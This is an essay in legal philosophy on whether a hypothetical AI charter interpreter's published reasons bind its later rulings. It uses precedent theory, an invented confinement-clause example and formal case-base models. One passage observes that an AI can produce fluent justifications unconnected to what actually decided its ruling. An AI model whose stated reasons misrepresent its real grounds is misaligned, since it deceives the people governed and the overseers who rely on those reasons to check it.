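# Published Reasons as Commitments: Whether an AI Interpreter's Stated Reasons Bind Its Later Rulings and Reveal Drift from a Founding Text

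## What a published reason is and what drift from a founding text means

A published reason is the justification that a decision-maker issues publicly with a ruling, such as the written explanation a court usually gives for its decision. These reasons tend to matter after the dispute ends. If a judge writes that a tenant may stay because the landlord kept accepting rent, the judge appears to have taken a view about every landlord who keeps accepting rent, and the next tenant's lawyer will quote the sentence.

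An AI interpreter is an AI system with authority to rule on what a founding text requires in particular cases. A founding text is a constitution or charter with fixed wording, which the interpreter applies but may not amend. Over some years, the interpreter's reasons would build up into a long public record. Outsiders could use that record to hold the system to its earlier reasons and to check whether its rulings were moving away from the text. These are separate matters, because an interpreter may follow its earlier reasons faithfully and still end up far from the charter.

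### Rulings, holdings and precedent

A ruling is a decision on what the law, or a founding text, requires in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment in the common law systems of England and the United States into the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning about that question, the court's answer, and the result, meaning who won. In its running example, a trustee, who holds property on behalf of another person, wrongly gives the property away. The beneficiary sues the recipient, who replies that the trustee had the legal power to make the transfer and that she knew nothing of any wrong. The court answers that a person who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back, and it explains why the lack of payment matters.

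Only part of that text binds later courts. Lawyers call this part the holding (or *ratio decidendi*). In the trust case, the holding is the proposition about recipients who have not paid. Remarks the judge makes in passing are called dicta. If the judge had added that a recipient who paid half the price could keep half the property, later courts would not have to follow that remark, because nobody in the case had paid half. Judges rarely label their holdings, so later courts have to read the whole judgment to work out what it decided.

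A precedent is an earlier ruling that constrains later ones in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who doubt one of their own earlier decisions will normally reconsider it, unless someone has come to rely on it. Courts and many other institutions, however, treat an earlier decision as a constraint even when they no longer think it right.

That constraint can be understood in more than one way. An earlier ruling may serve as evidence of what the law is, because able judges heard full argument and their answer is probably correct. Or the ruling may have authority of its own, so that the law is what the court stated because the court stated it. Modern common law follows a strong version of the second view. A later court must follow even a precedent that misread the law, unless it has the power to overrule the precedent (strip it of binding force) or can distinguish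 it (decline to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant respect). This is awkward for an interpreter of a charter, because once rulings carry authority of their own, later rulings can build on a mistaken one.

Cohen (2009), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, argues that legal thought now treats the rule of law as inseparable from the expectation that officials justify their decisions. She argues that giving reasons supports predictable and consistent government, and that a duty to give them protects people from abuse better than other ways of deciding do. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares judges with AI models, mentions a more practical benefit, which is that a judge's reasons inform later decision-makers who will use the case as a precedent. These benefits depend on some connection between a decision-maker's published reasons and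 that same decision-maker's later rulings. The strength of that connection, for judges or for machines, is partly a question of fact.

### Reasons and causes

A reason can justify a ruling without having produced it. Suppose the judge in the trust case disliked the recipient and would otherwise have found a way to rule for her. The written argument about unpaid recipients might still be legally sound and support the order, but it would not explain why the judge made it. A reader can assess the justification by asking whether the argument supports the outcome. To find the cause, the reader would have to know whether the outcome would have changed without some consideration, and a reader cannot learn that from a single judgment. Caputo notes in a footnote that lawyers hotly debate how much considerations outside precedent influence judges, and that the answer is hard to determine.

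A decision and the words of its stated reason can come from different sources. In 2023 the English judge Sir Colin Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer, could recognise an acceptable version of it, and took full personal responsibility for what went into the judgment. An AI interpreter, however, supplies both the decision and the words. This is a worry because a language model can produce a fluent legal argument for an outcome whether or not anything in the argument determined it.

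When a judge's published reason differs from what caused her ruling, the reason is less useful for predicting her later rulings than for holding her to it. If she publishes a reason she does not believe, the next litigant can still quote it back to her, though whether she then owes that litigant the same treatment is debatable. But her reason may be worth very little as evidence of how she will decide when nobody quotes it.

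### What AI systems decide today

The closest thing to an AI adjudicator in service is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the system makes a preliminary decision and drafts an award "with brief reasoning", and a human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The tool handles only two-party construction disputes in which both sides consent and argue on documents alone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not yet issued an award as of March 2026.

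Lawmakers and judges mostly let AI assist with legal decisions but not make them. Mayer Brown reports that a California statute will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI from January 2027, and that a Quebec court has annulled an award because of such delegation. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it.

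The arbitration tool does not publish its reasons either. The Association keeps awards confidential, and Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) notes that the parties never see the AI's draft. The article also suggests that the arbitrator who signs may depart from that draft less than the rules allow, because a first draft tends to set the tone and substance of the final version. An AI system that permanently interprets a constitution and publishes its reasons to everyone the constitution governs is hypothetical, and the example that follows is invented.

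### The confinement clause

A hypothetical town has a charter, an administrator who runs the town, and an AI interpreter that rules whenever a resident challenges one of the administrator's orders. One clause of the charter reads: "The administrator may confine residents only to prevent grave and imminent danger to life."

The first challenge comes during a flood. The administrator has ordered people from the low streets to stay inside public buildings on higher ground. The water keeps coming back, and the order runs for seven weeks. A resident concedes the danger but objects to the length. The interpreter upholds the order. Its published reason is that the clause sets no time limit, that the danger stayed grave and imminent throughout, and that a confinement should be judged by what it prevents rather than how long it lasts. Few people in the town object.

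Two years later, doctors find that some residents have just caught an infection. It is often fatal, but carriers cannot pass it on for about the first ten months. The administrator confines these residents at once. The danger is real and grave, but it is not imminent in any ordinary sense of the word. The interpreter upholds this order too. In its published reason, it cites the flood ruling for the test of what a confinement prevents, and adds that preventing an imminent danger means acting before the danger becomes imminent.

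In the third case, nobody is ill. A statistical model forecasts that an outbreak is likely in one crowded district next winter, and the administrator confines the district in autumn. The interpreter upholds the order, reasoning that the infection ruling already allows action before a danger is imminent and that a reliable forecast identifies something to prevent.

None of these reasons is silly. The clause gives the second one some support, because "to prevent imminent danger" is ambiguous. Most people would take it to mean averting the deaths that a present emergency threatens, but it can also mean stopping an emergency from ever arising. Under the second meaning, the word "imminent" excludes hardly anything, because almost any precaution stops some later emergency. By the time of the third ruling, the word will still be in the charter but will no longer protect residents.

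### Drift, and what it is not

Drift is a cumulative movement of rulings away from what the founding text supports, whether or not any single ruling is plainly wrong. It can happen without bad faith or any change in the interpreter, because even an unchanged system's rulings can move a little further from the text each time it builds on its last one.

A single error differs from drift. If the interpreter misread a river gauge and upheld a confinement for a flood that threatened nobody, it would wrong the residents, but it could still apply the clause correctly in the next flood case. An error becomes the start of drift when later rulings build on it, which a strong doctrine of precedent encourages.

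Open amendment is also different from drift. If the townspeople voted to replace "imminent" with "foreseeable", the third ruling might well become correct, and everyone could name the day the law changed. Drift can produce much the same result without a vote or a date, through an interpreter that has no power to amend the law.

Drift can be hard to distinguish from legitimate development. Suppose the administrator orders a resident to wear a tag that sounds an alarm at the town limits. The drafters never considered whether such a tag would "confine" her, but the interpreter has to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as legally indeterminate because more than one outcome would not be wrong. A court that picks one of those outcomes changes the law without making an error. Caputo treats this process as an ordinary part of judging, in which a rule's meaning becomes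 clearer as judges apply it to varied facts. Rulings are therefore legitimate development when they choose among the answers the text leaves open, and drift when they go outside those answers.

People will disagree about which answers those are. A resident who thinks the purpose of a clause should govern its words may defend the infection ruling as sensible development and complain that "drift" is just a name for interpretations someone else dislikes. The complaint has some merit, and for the infection ruling it may never be fully answered. It is much weaker against the third ruling. If a forecast is enough, it is hard to think of a confinement the clause would still forbid for lack of imminence. A reading that leaves a limiting word with nothing to limit is hard to defend as an interpretation of that word.

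In a harder version of the story, outsiders cannot inspect the interpreter's workings and may never learn the full facts of each case. They have only the published reasons, which arrive one at a time over several years. Could they tell that something had changed, and when?

A reader is more likely to notice drift by comparing each ruling with the charter than by comparing it only with the previous ruling, because each step between rulings is short and comes with a citation. She still has to decide which ruling counts as the moment of change. The infection ruling is the obvious candidate, since its outcome is the first to depart from the ordinary meaning of the clause, but it relied on a sentence in the flood ruling about what a confinement prevents. The flood was imminent on any view, so that sentence was much broader than the result required. A lawyer might well have dismissed it as dicta,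 and someone reading the ruling on the day it came out would have had little reason to pause over it.

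## How giving a reason commits the giver to a general principle

The flood ruling contained a remark that applied to far more than floods. In *Giving Reasons*, a 1995 article in the Stanford Law Review, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that almost every reason is more general than the decision it supports, and that giving one therefore creates a commitment. He restated the argument in later work. The argument starts with what a reason is and ends with what other people may expect of the person who gives it, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

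### Schauer's argument

If a man says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, his reason applies to every other day with rain in the forecast. Schauer finds the same pattern in judicial opinions. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.*, a child died under a sand pile, and the parent relied on a doctrine that makes landowners liable for hazards likely to attract children. The California Supreme Court had only one sand pile to rule on, but it rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general fall outside the doctrine.

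A reason given to support another reason applies to even more cases. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives because laws of that kind invade privacy. Lawyers then used the Court's privacy reasoning in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

A person who gives a reason endorses it for the other cases it covers. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives money to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend asks whether he will also give to another charity that does the same. Schauer can still refuse, since the second charity may differ in some way or he may have run out of money. But he owes the friend some such explanation, because he can hardly reply that feeding starving children is no reason to give. Lawyers call a court "unprincipled" when it rests a decision on a reason that it will not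 follow elsewhere.

Schauer also argues that people plan around the reasons they hear. He compares giving a reason to making a promise, because it is wrong to lead someone to rely on a statement and then go back on it. For example, a landlord who reads that another landlord's tenant may stay because that landlord kept accepting rent will think harder about accepting the next cheque.

Schauer concludes that the court has a prima facie commitment, meaning an obligation to follow its earlier reason unless it has a good enough reason to depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains that W. D. Ross used "prima facie" for duties, such as gratitude, that always have some claim on a person but need not settle what she should do overall. Schauer's commitment is similar. A lawyer who wants to escape a sentence in an earlier opinion can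 call it dicta or point to different facts, but she has to explain why it doesn't bind the court, while her opponent can simply quote it.

A court that gives a reason therefore commits itself on cases it has never seen. The town's interpreter, for example, was not considering any infection when it ruled on the flood. Schauer accepts this as a drawback of giving reasons. A broader reason leaves a court less freedom in later cases, and he thinks a court that explains little may be well aware of this rather than lazy or careless.

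### A reason the Supreme Court dropped and a reason it kept

Schauer's main example of a broken commitment concerns racially restrictive covenants, agreements between property owners not to let people of certain races buy or occupy their homes. The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, but it does not govern private individuals. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the covenants alone violated nobody's rights under the Amendment, but that a state court enforcing one was acting as the state and so denied equal protection. The owners and buyers had both been willing to make the sales, and the Court said the buyers would have been free to move in "but for the active intervention of the State courts" (quoted in Infoplease's *Shelley v. Kraemer (1948)*).

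This reason applies very widely, because almost every private right ultimately depends on a court to enforce it. In *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, the Columbia law professor Wechsler (1959) asked whether a state court may give effect to a will that draws a racial line, or help a homeowner against a trespasser if the homeowner's motive for excluding him is race. If judicial enforcement turns private discrimination into state discrimination, the answer to both should be no. Wechsler found that the Court had not faced either problem.

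The Court afterwards applied this reason unevenly. In *Barrows v. Jackson* (1953), it extended the reason to a claim for damages against a seller who had broken a covenant. Chief Justice Vinson, who had written the *Shelley* opinion, dissented alone. Wechsler records that Vinson wanted to distinguish a suit for damages from a court order enforcing the covenant. Three years later, the Court considered the case of a worker whose employer had dismissed her for belonging to the Communist Party. A state court had upheld the dismissal under a labour agreement. The majority treated the case as a matter of contract interpretation, and only the three dissenters thought that *Shelley* had any bearing on it. Schauer adds that the Court carefully avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases about racially restricted trusts and about trespass charges against sit-in demonstrators.

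His contrasting example is *New York v. United States* (1992), about a federal law that told states how to regulate radioactive waste. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that the federal government may not compel states to enact or run a federal regulatory programme. Her sentence did not mention waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court applied it to a law that made local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The government's lawyers had argued that this law was different because the police were only carrying out instructions and had no policy to make. The Court considered that difference and found that it did not save the law.

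*Shelley* does not refute Schauer, because his claim is about what the Court was obliged to do, and people do not always meet their obligations. Wechsler complained about the case eleven years later, which suggests that at least some lawyers thought the Court had some obligation. But the case shows that publishing a reason, even a famous one, may not be enough to make the court that gave it follow it.

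### Hare, Wechsler, Dworkin and Scalia

Other writers have reached similar conclusions from different starting points, and they disagree about what the commitment is to.

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare located this commitment in the logic of moral judgement. He held that someone who says a person ought to do something must say the same of anyone whose situation has the same features, a property he called universalizability. In one of his examples, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B thinks he ought to have A locked up, he must accept that C ought to have B locked up. B has this commitment even if he never tells anyone what he thinks, so publication adds nothing to it. The commitment allows no exceptions, but Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. A universal principle names no particular individual, and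 it may be as detailed as its author likes. A judge could therefore meet Hare's requirement by describing the first case so minutely that no later case will ever match it.

Wechsler thought that a court may overrule elected officials only on principle. He defined a principled decision as one resting on reasons whose generality and neutrality "transcend any immediate result that is involved". He proposed that judges test a reason by applying it to other cases it covers, preferably ones in which it would benefit someone with an opposing interest.

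One of Wechsler's stories shows why the test has to use reasons rather than results. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented in the Dred Scott case, arguing that a free Black man could be a citizen and that Congress could forbid slavery in the territories. In 1862 he argued that President Lincoln's proclamation freeing slaves in the rebel states was unconstitutional. The records of his Harvard class praised the dissent and then described the later opinion as "seemingly adverse to the above". Wechsler saw no contradiction, because a person can believe that Congress may ban slavery in a territory and that a president may not, on his own authority, abolish property that state law protects. The two positions conflict only if Curtis is judged solely by whether he helped the slaves. An outsider who judged the town's interpreter by counting wins for the administrator would make the same mistake.

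The test cannot be applied where a court gives no reasons. After *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) held segregated public schools unconstitutional, the Court extended the ruling to parks, golf courses and beaches in brief, unexplained orders. Wechsler objected that nobody could tell whether the Court had condemned all state segregation or only the kinds it had ruled on.

Wechsler had more trouble with *Brown* itself. He thought segregation by law denied people the freedom to associate, that integration forced association on people who did not want it, and that a court needed a neutral principle for preferring one claim to the other. He hoped such a principle existed but admitted he had not yet written the opinion. *Neutral Principles in the 1950's* asks how he could have believed that defending freedom also required defending the legality of racial domination. It answers that American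 intellectuals of the period sharply distinguished controversial values from supposedly uncontroversial questions of framework.

This criticism has some force against every argument from generality. A reason covers the cases that resemble the first one in the relevant respect, but someone has to decide which respect is relevant. Wechsler could not use his demand for generality to choose between two descriptions of segregation. If segregation is a limit on whom people may associate with, it burdens both races, and the neutral principle is hard to find. The principle is fairly easy to state if segregation is a way of keeping one race subordinate. Wechsler considered this second description but thought it would draw courts into examining legislators' motives.

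Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, asked officials for what he called articulate consistency, which means making only those decisions that they can justify within a theory that also justifies their other decisions. *Taking Dworkin Seriously* (2009) credits him with establishing that hard cases have right answers and that this is the method for discovering and expressing them. On his account, a later judge looks for the principle that best justifies the earlier rulings, which may not be the one the earlier judge wrote down. She may also set some rulings aside as mistakes. The town's interpreter could therefore decide that the flood ruling was correct because the danger was present throughout the seven weeks, and drop the remark about prevention without comment. Dworkin might well approve of the result, but Schauer would want an explanation for dropping the remark.

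In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), Justice Antonin Scalia says that when he announces a general rule as the basis of a decision, he constrains himself as well as the lower courts. If the facts of the next case make him want the opposite outcome, he must still follow the rule. A judge who says only that "on balance" the law was violated can say next time that, on balance, it was not. Scalia attributes the constraint to criticism by lawyers and scholars. He calls it a commonplace that such criticism is the one effective check on arbitrary judges, and he points out that critics can rarely prove two "on balance" opinions inconsistent.

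Scalia also thought that a firm rule helps a judge who has to do something unpopular. It is easier to free a hated criminal when earlier cases plainly require it than when the judge has only concluded that, on balance, the absence of the man's lawyer from an identity parade may have made the trial unfair. All this is plausible, but Scalia's claim that a judge who has committed himself will be "unable" to indulge his preferences is surely too strong, since Vinson had committed himself in *Shelley* and still dissented in *Barrows*.

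### How much a reason endorses

In *Resource Allocation and the Duty to Give Reasons*, Stanton-Ife (2006) criticises Schauer's second step, from giving a reason to endorsing it elsewhere, for overstating what giving a reason commits a person to. The paper concerns health care. In the English "Child B" case of 1995, a health authority had refused to pay for further treatment of a seriously ill child. Mr Justice Laws said that in matters of life and death an authority must do more than "toll the bell of tight resources" and must explain its system of priorities. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision.

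Rationing makes the commitment look excessive. Suppose an authority refuses a treatment because it is unlikely to work. On a strong reading of Schauer, the authority must then refuse every later patient whose chances are as poor. But the next treatment might cost a tenth as much, or the next patient might have no other option. The official who wrote the refusal probably meant that the poor odds counted heavily in this case, so a rule about poor odds would hold her to something she never claimed.

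Schauer's own examples differ in how strong a commitment a reason creates. He takes the man with the umbrella to imply that he will carry it whenever the forecast is for rain. Schauer also mentions a doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol. She implies only that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe the drug to any patient who has it, and other facts about a patient may outweigh that reason. The doctor's commitment is much easier to defend because it doesn't require high cholesterol to be enough on its own to justify the prescription.

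In a ruling, though, an interpreter usually claims more than the doctor does. When it upholds an order because the danger stayed grave and imminent, it treats those facts as sufficient to outweigh everything the resident said against the order. If a second case has the same facts on both sides and no new ones, the interpreter cannot justify a different ruling by saying that the danger was only one reason among others. The commitment of a court or an interpreter therefore lies between the doctor's and the umbrella carrier's. It covers the conflict between considerations that the ruling resolved, and it weakens as new considerations come in.

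Stanton-Ife holds that nothing in the nature of reason-giving rules out a duty on health authorities to explain these decisions, and that the strongest case for such a duty is respect for citizens. The worry is legalism, which could hamper the people who have to make the decisions. Overstating how far a reason commits its giver would presumably make that worse, because an official who expects her critics to read every explanation as a rule has a good motive to explain as little as she can.

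### Facts that count differently in different cases

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or may be a reason against it. This view, which he calls the holism of reasons, would undermine even the doctor's modest commitment.

Dancy's plainest example is about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so it has not simply been outweighed by stronger evidence. Dancy gives a parallel example about action. If an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes with private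 life where law has no business, the illegality can be a reason to do it in protest.

Confinement orders could provide similar cases. A week's public notice counts in favour of a confinement order in a slow flood, because people can collect their medicines first. In an epidemic, the same notice might count against the order, because carriers would use the week to leave town.

If Dancy is right, a stated reason may apply only to the case it is given for. Suppose someone says, "That is stealing, and therefore you should not do it." This can be read as an argument with an unstated premise, that stealing is always wrong, in which case the speaker has endorsed a principle. Dancy reads it as a report that this act is wrong because it is stealing. On his reading, the argument has no missing premise, so there is no principle to hold the speaker to.

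A common reply is to add the missing circumstances to the principle. The full reason for believing the thing is red would then be that it looks red and the viewer has taken no such drug. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions a popular argument of this type from supervenience, the idea that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that a sufficiently complete description of an act would yield a principle without exceptions. This is close to Hare's position and has the same limitation. Nobody could write the complete description, and a published ruling contains at most a few pages of it. The argument may show that there is a principle behind the ruling, but not that the ruling states it.

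Berker (2007) raises a different objection to the theory. Particularists, who share Dancy's general outlook, tend to say that no finite formula captures when a fact gives rise to a reason or how the reasons in a situation combine. Berker argues that anyone who holds both views has no coherent notion of a reason for action. The dispute is still open, but if Berker is right, the most radical form of holism cannot be used against Schauer, because it would leave nothing for either side to argue about.

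For a court or an interpreter, a simpler reply is that law can require a fact to be treated the same way every time. Dancy describes how an ideally sensitive moral judge thinks, but a legal system has other aims, and Scalia openly accepts that every generalisation distorts some cases a little in exchange for a clear rule. Some facts also matter in every case because the founding text names them. The drafters of the town's charter wrote imminence of danger into the clause as a factor that counts towards confinement, so an interpreter may not find it irrelevant in a particular case. Holism is a much better objection to the reasons an interpreter adds for itself, such as the test of what a confinement prevents.

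Dancy also allows earlier cases some use. Two particularists who disagree can compare the present case with a simpler one and learn "not how things must be here, but how they might very well be". This gives earlier cases less force than Schauer wants, but each of Dancy's own examples includes an account of what changed. A red appearance stopped being evidence of red because of the drug, and illegality stopped counting against the act because the law was an intrusion. If someone said that a red appearance was evidence of red yesterday and of blue today, but could not say what had changed, no particularist would have to believe her. Holism is therefore a good argument against automatic commitment to a stated reason, but someone who accepts it can still owe an explanation when she treats the same fact differently in a later case.

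### Whether anyone has to rely on the reason

Schauer's argument depends less on reliance than the comparison with promises suggests. Suppose the interpreter upholds the flood order on Monday. On Tuesday it hears a second resident from the same street with exactly the same complaint, and it releases her without explanation. The first resident has a legitimate grievance even though nobody has relied on Monday's reason, since hardly anyone has had time to read it. He objects that the interpreter has treated two people in the same position differently. Scalia illustrates this point with children, who will accept almost any arbitrary rule about when they may watch television, but not a brother or sister watching when they cannot.

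The argument from reliance is also circular. People may reasonably rely on a court's reason only if they have grounds to expect the court to follow it. If a court had always treated its reasons as applying only to the case at hand, a person who planned her business around them would have been unwise, and the court would not have wronged her by deciding the next case differently. Reliance seems to strengthen an existing commitment, but it does not explain how the commitment arose.

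A further problem is specific to founding texts. After the infection ruling, the administrator might rely on the interpreter's new reading of "imminent" and spend a good part of the town's budget on an isolation building. But the residents have arranged their lives on the assumption that the charter's words have their ordinary meaning. If the interpreter were bound by its published reasons because people had relied on them, its commitment to a mistaken reading would grow stronger with every year that people relied on it, and those who had trusted the text would be harmed.

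Another ground for the commitment is the predictability that Cohen expects from reason-giving. This ground concerns people's ability to plan in future, so it applies even if no one has planned anything yet. Wechsler's ground is legitimacy. He thought that if judges' reasons serve only the result in hand, the courts are functioning as "a naked power organ" and have no special claim to respect as courts. Of all these grounds, his may suit an AI interpreter best. No one elected it, and its rulings deserve obedience only if they apply the charter and do not simply favour one side. It would struggle to show this if each of its reasons applied to only one case.

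None of these grounds depends on what the decision-maker privately thought, so an insincere reason commits her as much as an honest one, although she may be less inclined to honour it. The commitment also belongs to the office rather than its holder, so a new judge inherits her court's reasons. This is another way it differs from a promise, which a successor does not normally inherit. If the town replaced its interpreter with a newer model, residents could still quote the old rulings, and the new system would have to address them.

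### Follow the reason or explain the difference

After these objections, Schauer's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. A decision-maker who has published a reason must, in a later case within its scope, either follow it or explain why the case is different. The earlier consideration may still count but be outweighed by a new one, as when the doctor withholds a statin from a patient who reacts badly to it. Or it may not count at all in the new case, as with the red appearance and the drug. It helps if the decision-maker says which she means, because a consideration that was only outweighed should decide the case again when the competing consideration is absent.

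This duty matters even though a clever lawyer can always find some difference between two cases, because the difference is itself a published reason with its own scope. "That was the flood case" does not qualify as such a reason, because it identifies the earlier case but not the feature of it that mattered.

Suppose the administrator confines one street for two days to practise for the next flood. Nothing threatens anyone, and she argues that two days is no great burden. In the flood ruling, the interpreter upheld seven weeks of confinement on the ground that length was not the test. The residents can reply that if length did not count against a long confinement, it should not excuse a short one. The interpreter could follow its earlier reason and strike the order down, or it could uphold the order and explain that two days indoors is too short to be a confinement at all. If it upholds the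 order, the administrator may well issue another two-day order against people who have been criticising her. The interpreter will then have to allow it or find another difference, which will be harder to state without embarrassment. This applies Wechsler's test of a reason against an opposing interest, except that events supply the test case instead of the judge.

Sometimes the right explanation is that the earlier reason was wrong. Wechsler thought courts must be ready to re-examine a decision when someone makes a case against its reasoning, and he quoted Chief Justice Taney, who wanted the Court's constitutional opinions to remain open to discussion whenever people supposed them "founded in error". An open withdrawal satisfies the duty to follow or explain, because everyone can see what the interpreter has given up and why. When the administrator confined a district on the strength of a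 forecast, a resident could have asked the interpreter to withdraw its infection ruling as a misreading of "imminent". The duty would have allowed a withdrawal but not required one. The interpreter fully met its duty to its own earlier reasons when it cited the infection ruling, applied the reason in it, and upheld the order.

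## How far a stated reason reaches

A decision-maker has to follow an earlier reason, or explain the difference, only in cases within that reason's scope. Lawyers and logicians measure scope differently. In the flood ruling, the interpreter upheld a seven-week confinement because the danger stayed grave and imminent. Suppose that in the next flood the administrator confines a resident without first giving her a hearing. Whether the flood ruling settles her case depends on whether the interpreter must follow the rule it announced, the result it reached, or the way it ranked the considerations on each side.

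### Rules, results and rankings

Under the rule model, an earlier ruling binds through the rule the court announced in it. The flood ruling might stand for the rule "A confinement that prevents a grave and imminent danger is lawful, however long it lasts". On a strict version, the interpreter must apply those words to every case they fit, unless it has the power to overrule them. The resident who had no hearing would lose, because the rule makes no exception for her.

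Most legal theorists probably allow courts more freedom than that. They think a later court may distinguish the earlier case by adding an exception to its rule, such as "unless the residents had no hearing". But a court that could rewrite any rule it disliked would hardly be constrained. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered this worry with two conditions. The later court may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still produce the same outcome in the case that introduced the original rule and in any other case that relied on it. The interpreter could add the hearing exception if the residents in the first flood had a hearing. It could not add "unless the confinement lasts more than a month", because that exception would have freed them.

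Under the result model, an earlier ruling controls a later case only if the later case is at least as strong for the side that won, whatever rule the interpreter announced. If a seven-week confinement was lawful in a grave and imminent danger, then one of the same length must be lawful when the danger is equally grave and imminent and there is a further argument for confinement. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning, and it makes the interpreter's explanation almost irrelevant because a reader needs only the facts and the outcome.

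The philosopher John Horty developed a third account, the reason model, from an earlier proposal by Grant Lamond. On this account, a ruling records how the court ranked the reasons on each side, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, explain that on the result model a ruling shows only that everything in the winner's favour, taken together, outweighed everything against, whereas on the reason model it shows that the considerations the judge named were enough by themselves, even if the winner had others.

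Horty also proved that the reason model permits exactly the same decisions as the rule model with Raz's two conditions. A lawyer who thinks of precedent as rules that courts gradually narrow and one who thinks of it as a growing list of priorities therefore need not disagree about any case, though the list is easier to check.

### Checking a ruling against the record

A factor is a legally relevant fact that counts for one side of a dispute. In the flood case, the factors favouring confinement were that the danger was grave (G) and that it was imminent (I). The factor against confinement was that it was long (L). The interpreter upheld the order and gave {G, I} as its reason, where the brackets mean that the factors count together. A case base is a set of decided cases, each recorded with its facts, outcome and stated reason. For now the town's case base contains one case.

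The flood ruling creates a priority by ranking {G, I} above {L}. It also ranks any larger set of factors for confinement that includes G and I above {L}, since extra support cannot weaken the argument. In general, a ruling ranks a set of the winner's factors above a set of the loser's factors when the winner's set contains the whole stated reason and every factor in the loser's set was present in the case.

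A case base is inconsistent if it ranks one set above another and also ranks the second above the first. A new ruling respects precedent if adding it keeps the case base consistent.

Suppose another flood comes, and this time nobody can evacuate the residents (E). G, I and E now favor confinement, and only L favors release. To free the residents, the interpreter would have to give {L} as its reason. That would rank {L} above every combination of G, I and E, including {G, I}. This would contradict the earlier flood ruling, which ranks {G, I} above {L}, so the interpreter must uphold the order.

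Now take the resident who had no prior hearing (H). G and I favor upholding the order, while L and H favor freeing her. If the interpreter frees her for the reason {H}, it ranks {H} above {G, I}. This distinguishes the flood ruling without contradicting it, because everyone in that case had a hearing and the interpreter did not have to rank H. The interpreter could also uphold the order, which would rank {G, I} above {L, H}. Both outcomes are consistent with the record, but the interpreter cannot free her for the reason {L} alone, because it decided in the flood case that length does not outweigh a grave and imminent danger.

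The reason it chooses also affects how it must rule in the next case. If it frees her for the reason {H}, it must also free a resident whom the administrator confines briefly without a hearing during an equally grave and imminent danger. If it gives {L, H} instead, its reason doesn't settle whether to free that resident.

The result and reason models give the same answers in these examples because the interpreter's reason included every factor in favour of the flood order. They give different answers when the reason omits one. The table compares the accounts on the assumption that the administrator had also given the confined residents food and beds (F), and that the interpreter left this out of its reason. "Open" means that the earlier ruling allows either outcome.

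| Factors in the later case | Strict rule model | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, I, F and E against L | Uphold | Uphold | Uphold |
| G and I against L | Uphold | Open | Uphold |
| G, I and F against L and H | Uphold | Open | Open |
| G and F against L | Open | Open | Open |

In the second row, the administrator has confined people without food or beds. The result model allows the interpreter to treat this as a weaker case than the flood and free them, but the reason model does not, because the interpreter has already said that a grave and imminent danger was enough. In this case, publishing a reason works against the residents.

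The last row resembles the infection case, where the danger was grave but not imminent in the ordinary sense. None of the three accounts required the interpreter to uphold that confinement, at least if the flood ruling's rule was about grave and imminent dangers. Only the flood ruling's broader remark, that a confinement should be judged by what it prevents, could have controlled the infection case. People who use the rule model therefore must agree on which sentence contains the rule before they can apply it.

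Liu and colleagues use an example from trade secret law. A defendant obtained a secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had also disclosed the information to outsiders, and it was available elsewhere. The court ruled for the plaintiff because of the deception. If a later case involves only deception, security measures and availability elsewhere, the plaintiff must win again, since the court has already ranked deception above availability. If the defendant instead bribed an employee to learn about a product that anyone could take apart and copy, the court may decide either way, because no earlier case has compared those two factors.

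They also connect these models with classifiers, which assign an outcome to each set of facts. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier can match every case in it while also following *a fortiori* reasoning. Adding a factor that favours such a classifier's outcome, or removing one that opposes it, never changes that outcome. An outsider could, in principle, test whether an AI interpreter meets this requirement by asking it about slightly altered floods, without relying on its stated reasons.

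The models simplify by treating L as either present or absent, so a three-year confinement has the same factors as a seven-week one, and the flood ruling would control it. Horty has extended the reason model to facts that come in degrees, but this complicates the ranking of reasons. The basic models also rest on the assumption that a factor always favours the same side, which Jonathan Dancy would deny.

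### Giving reasons while committing to little

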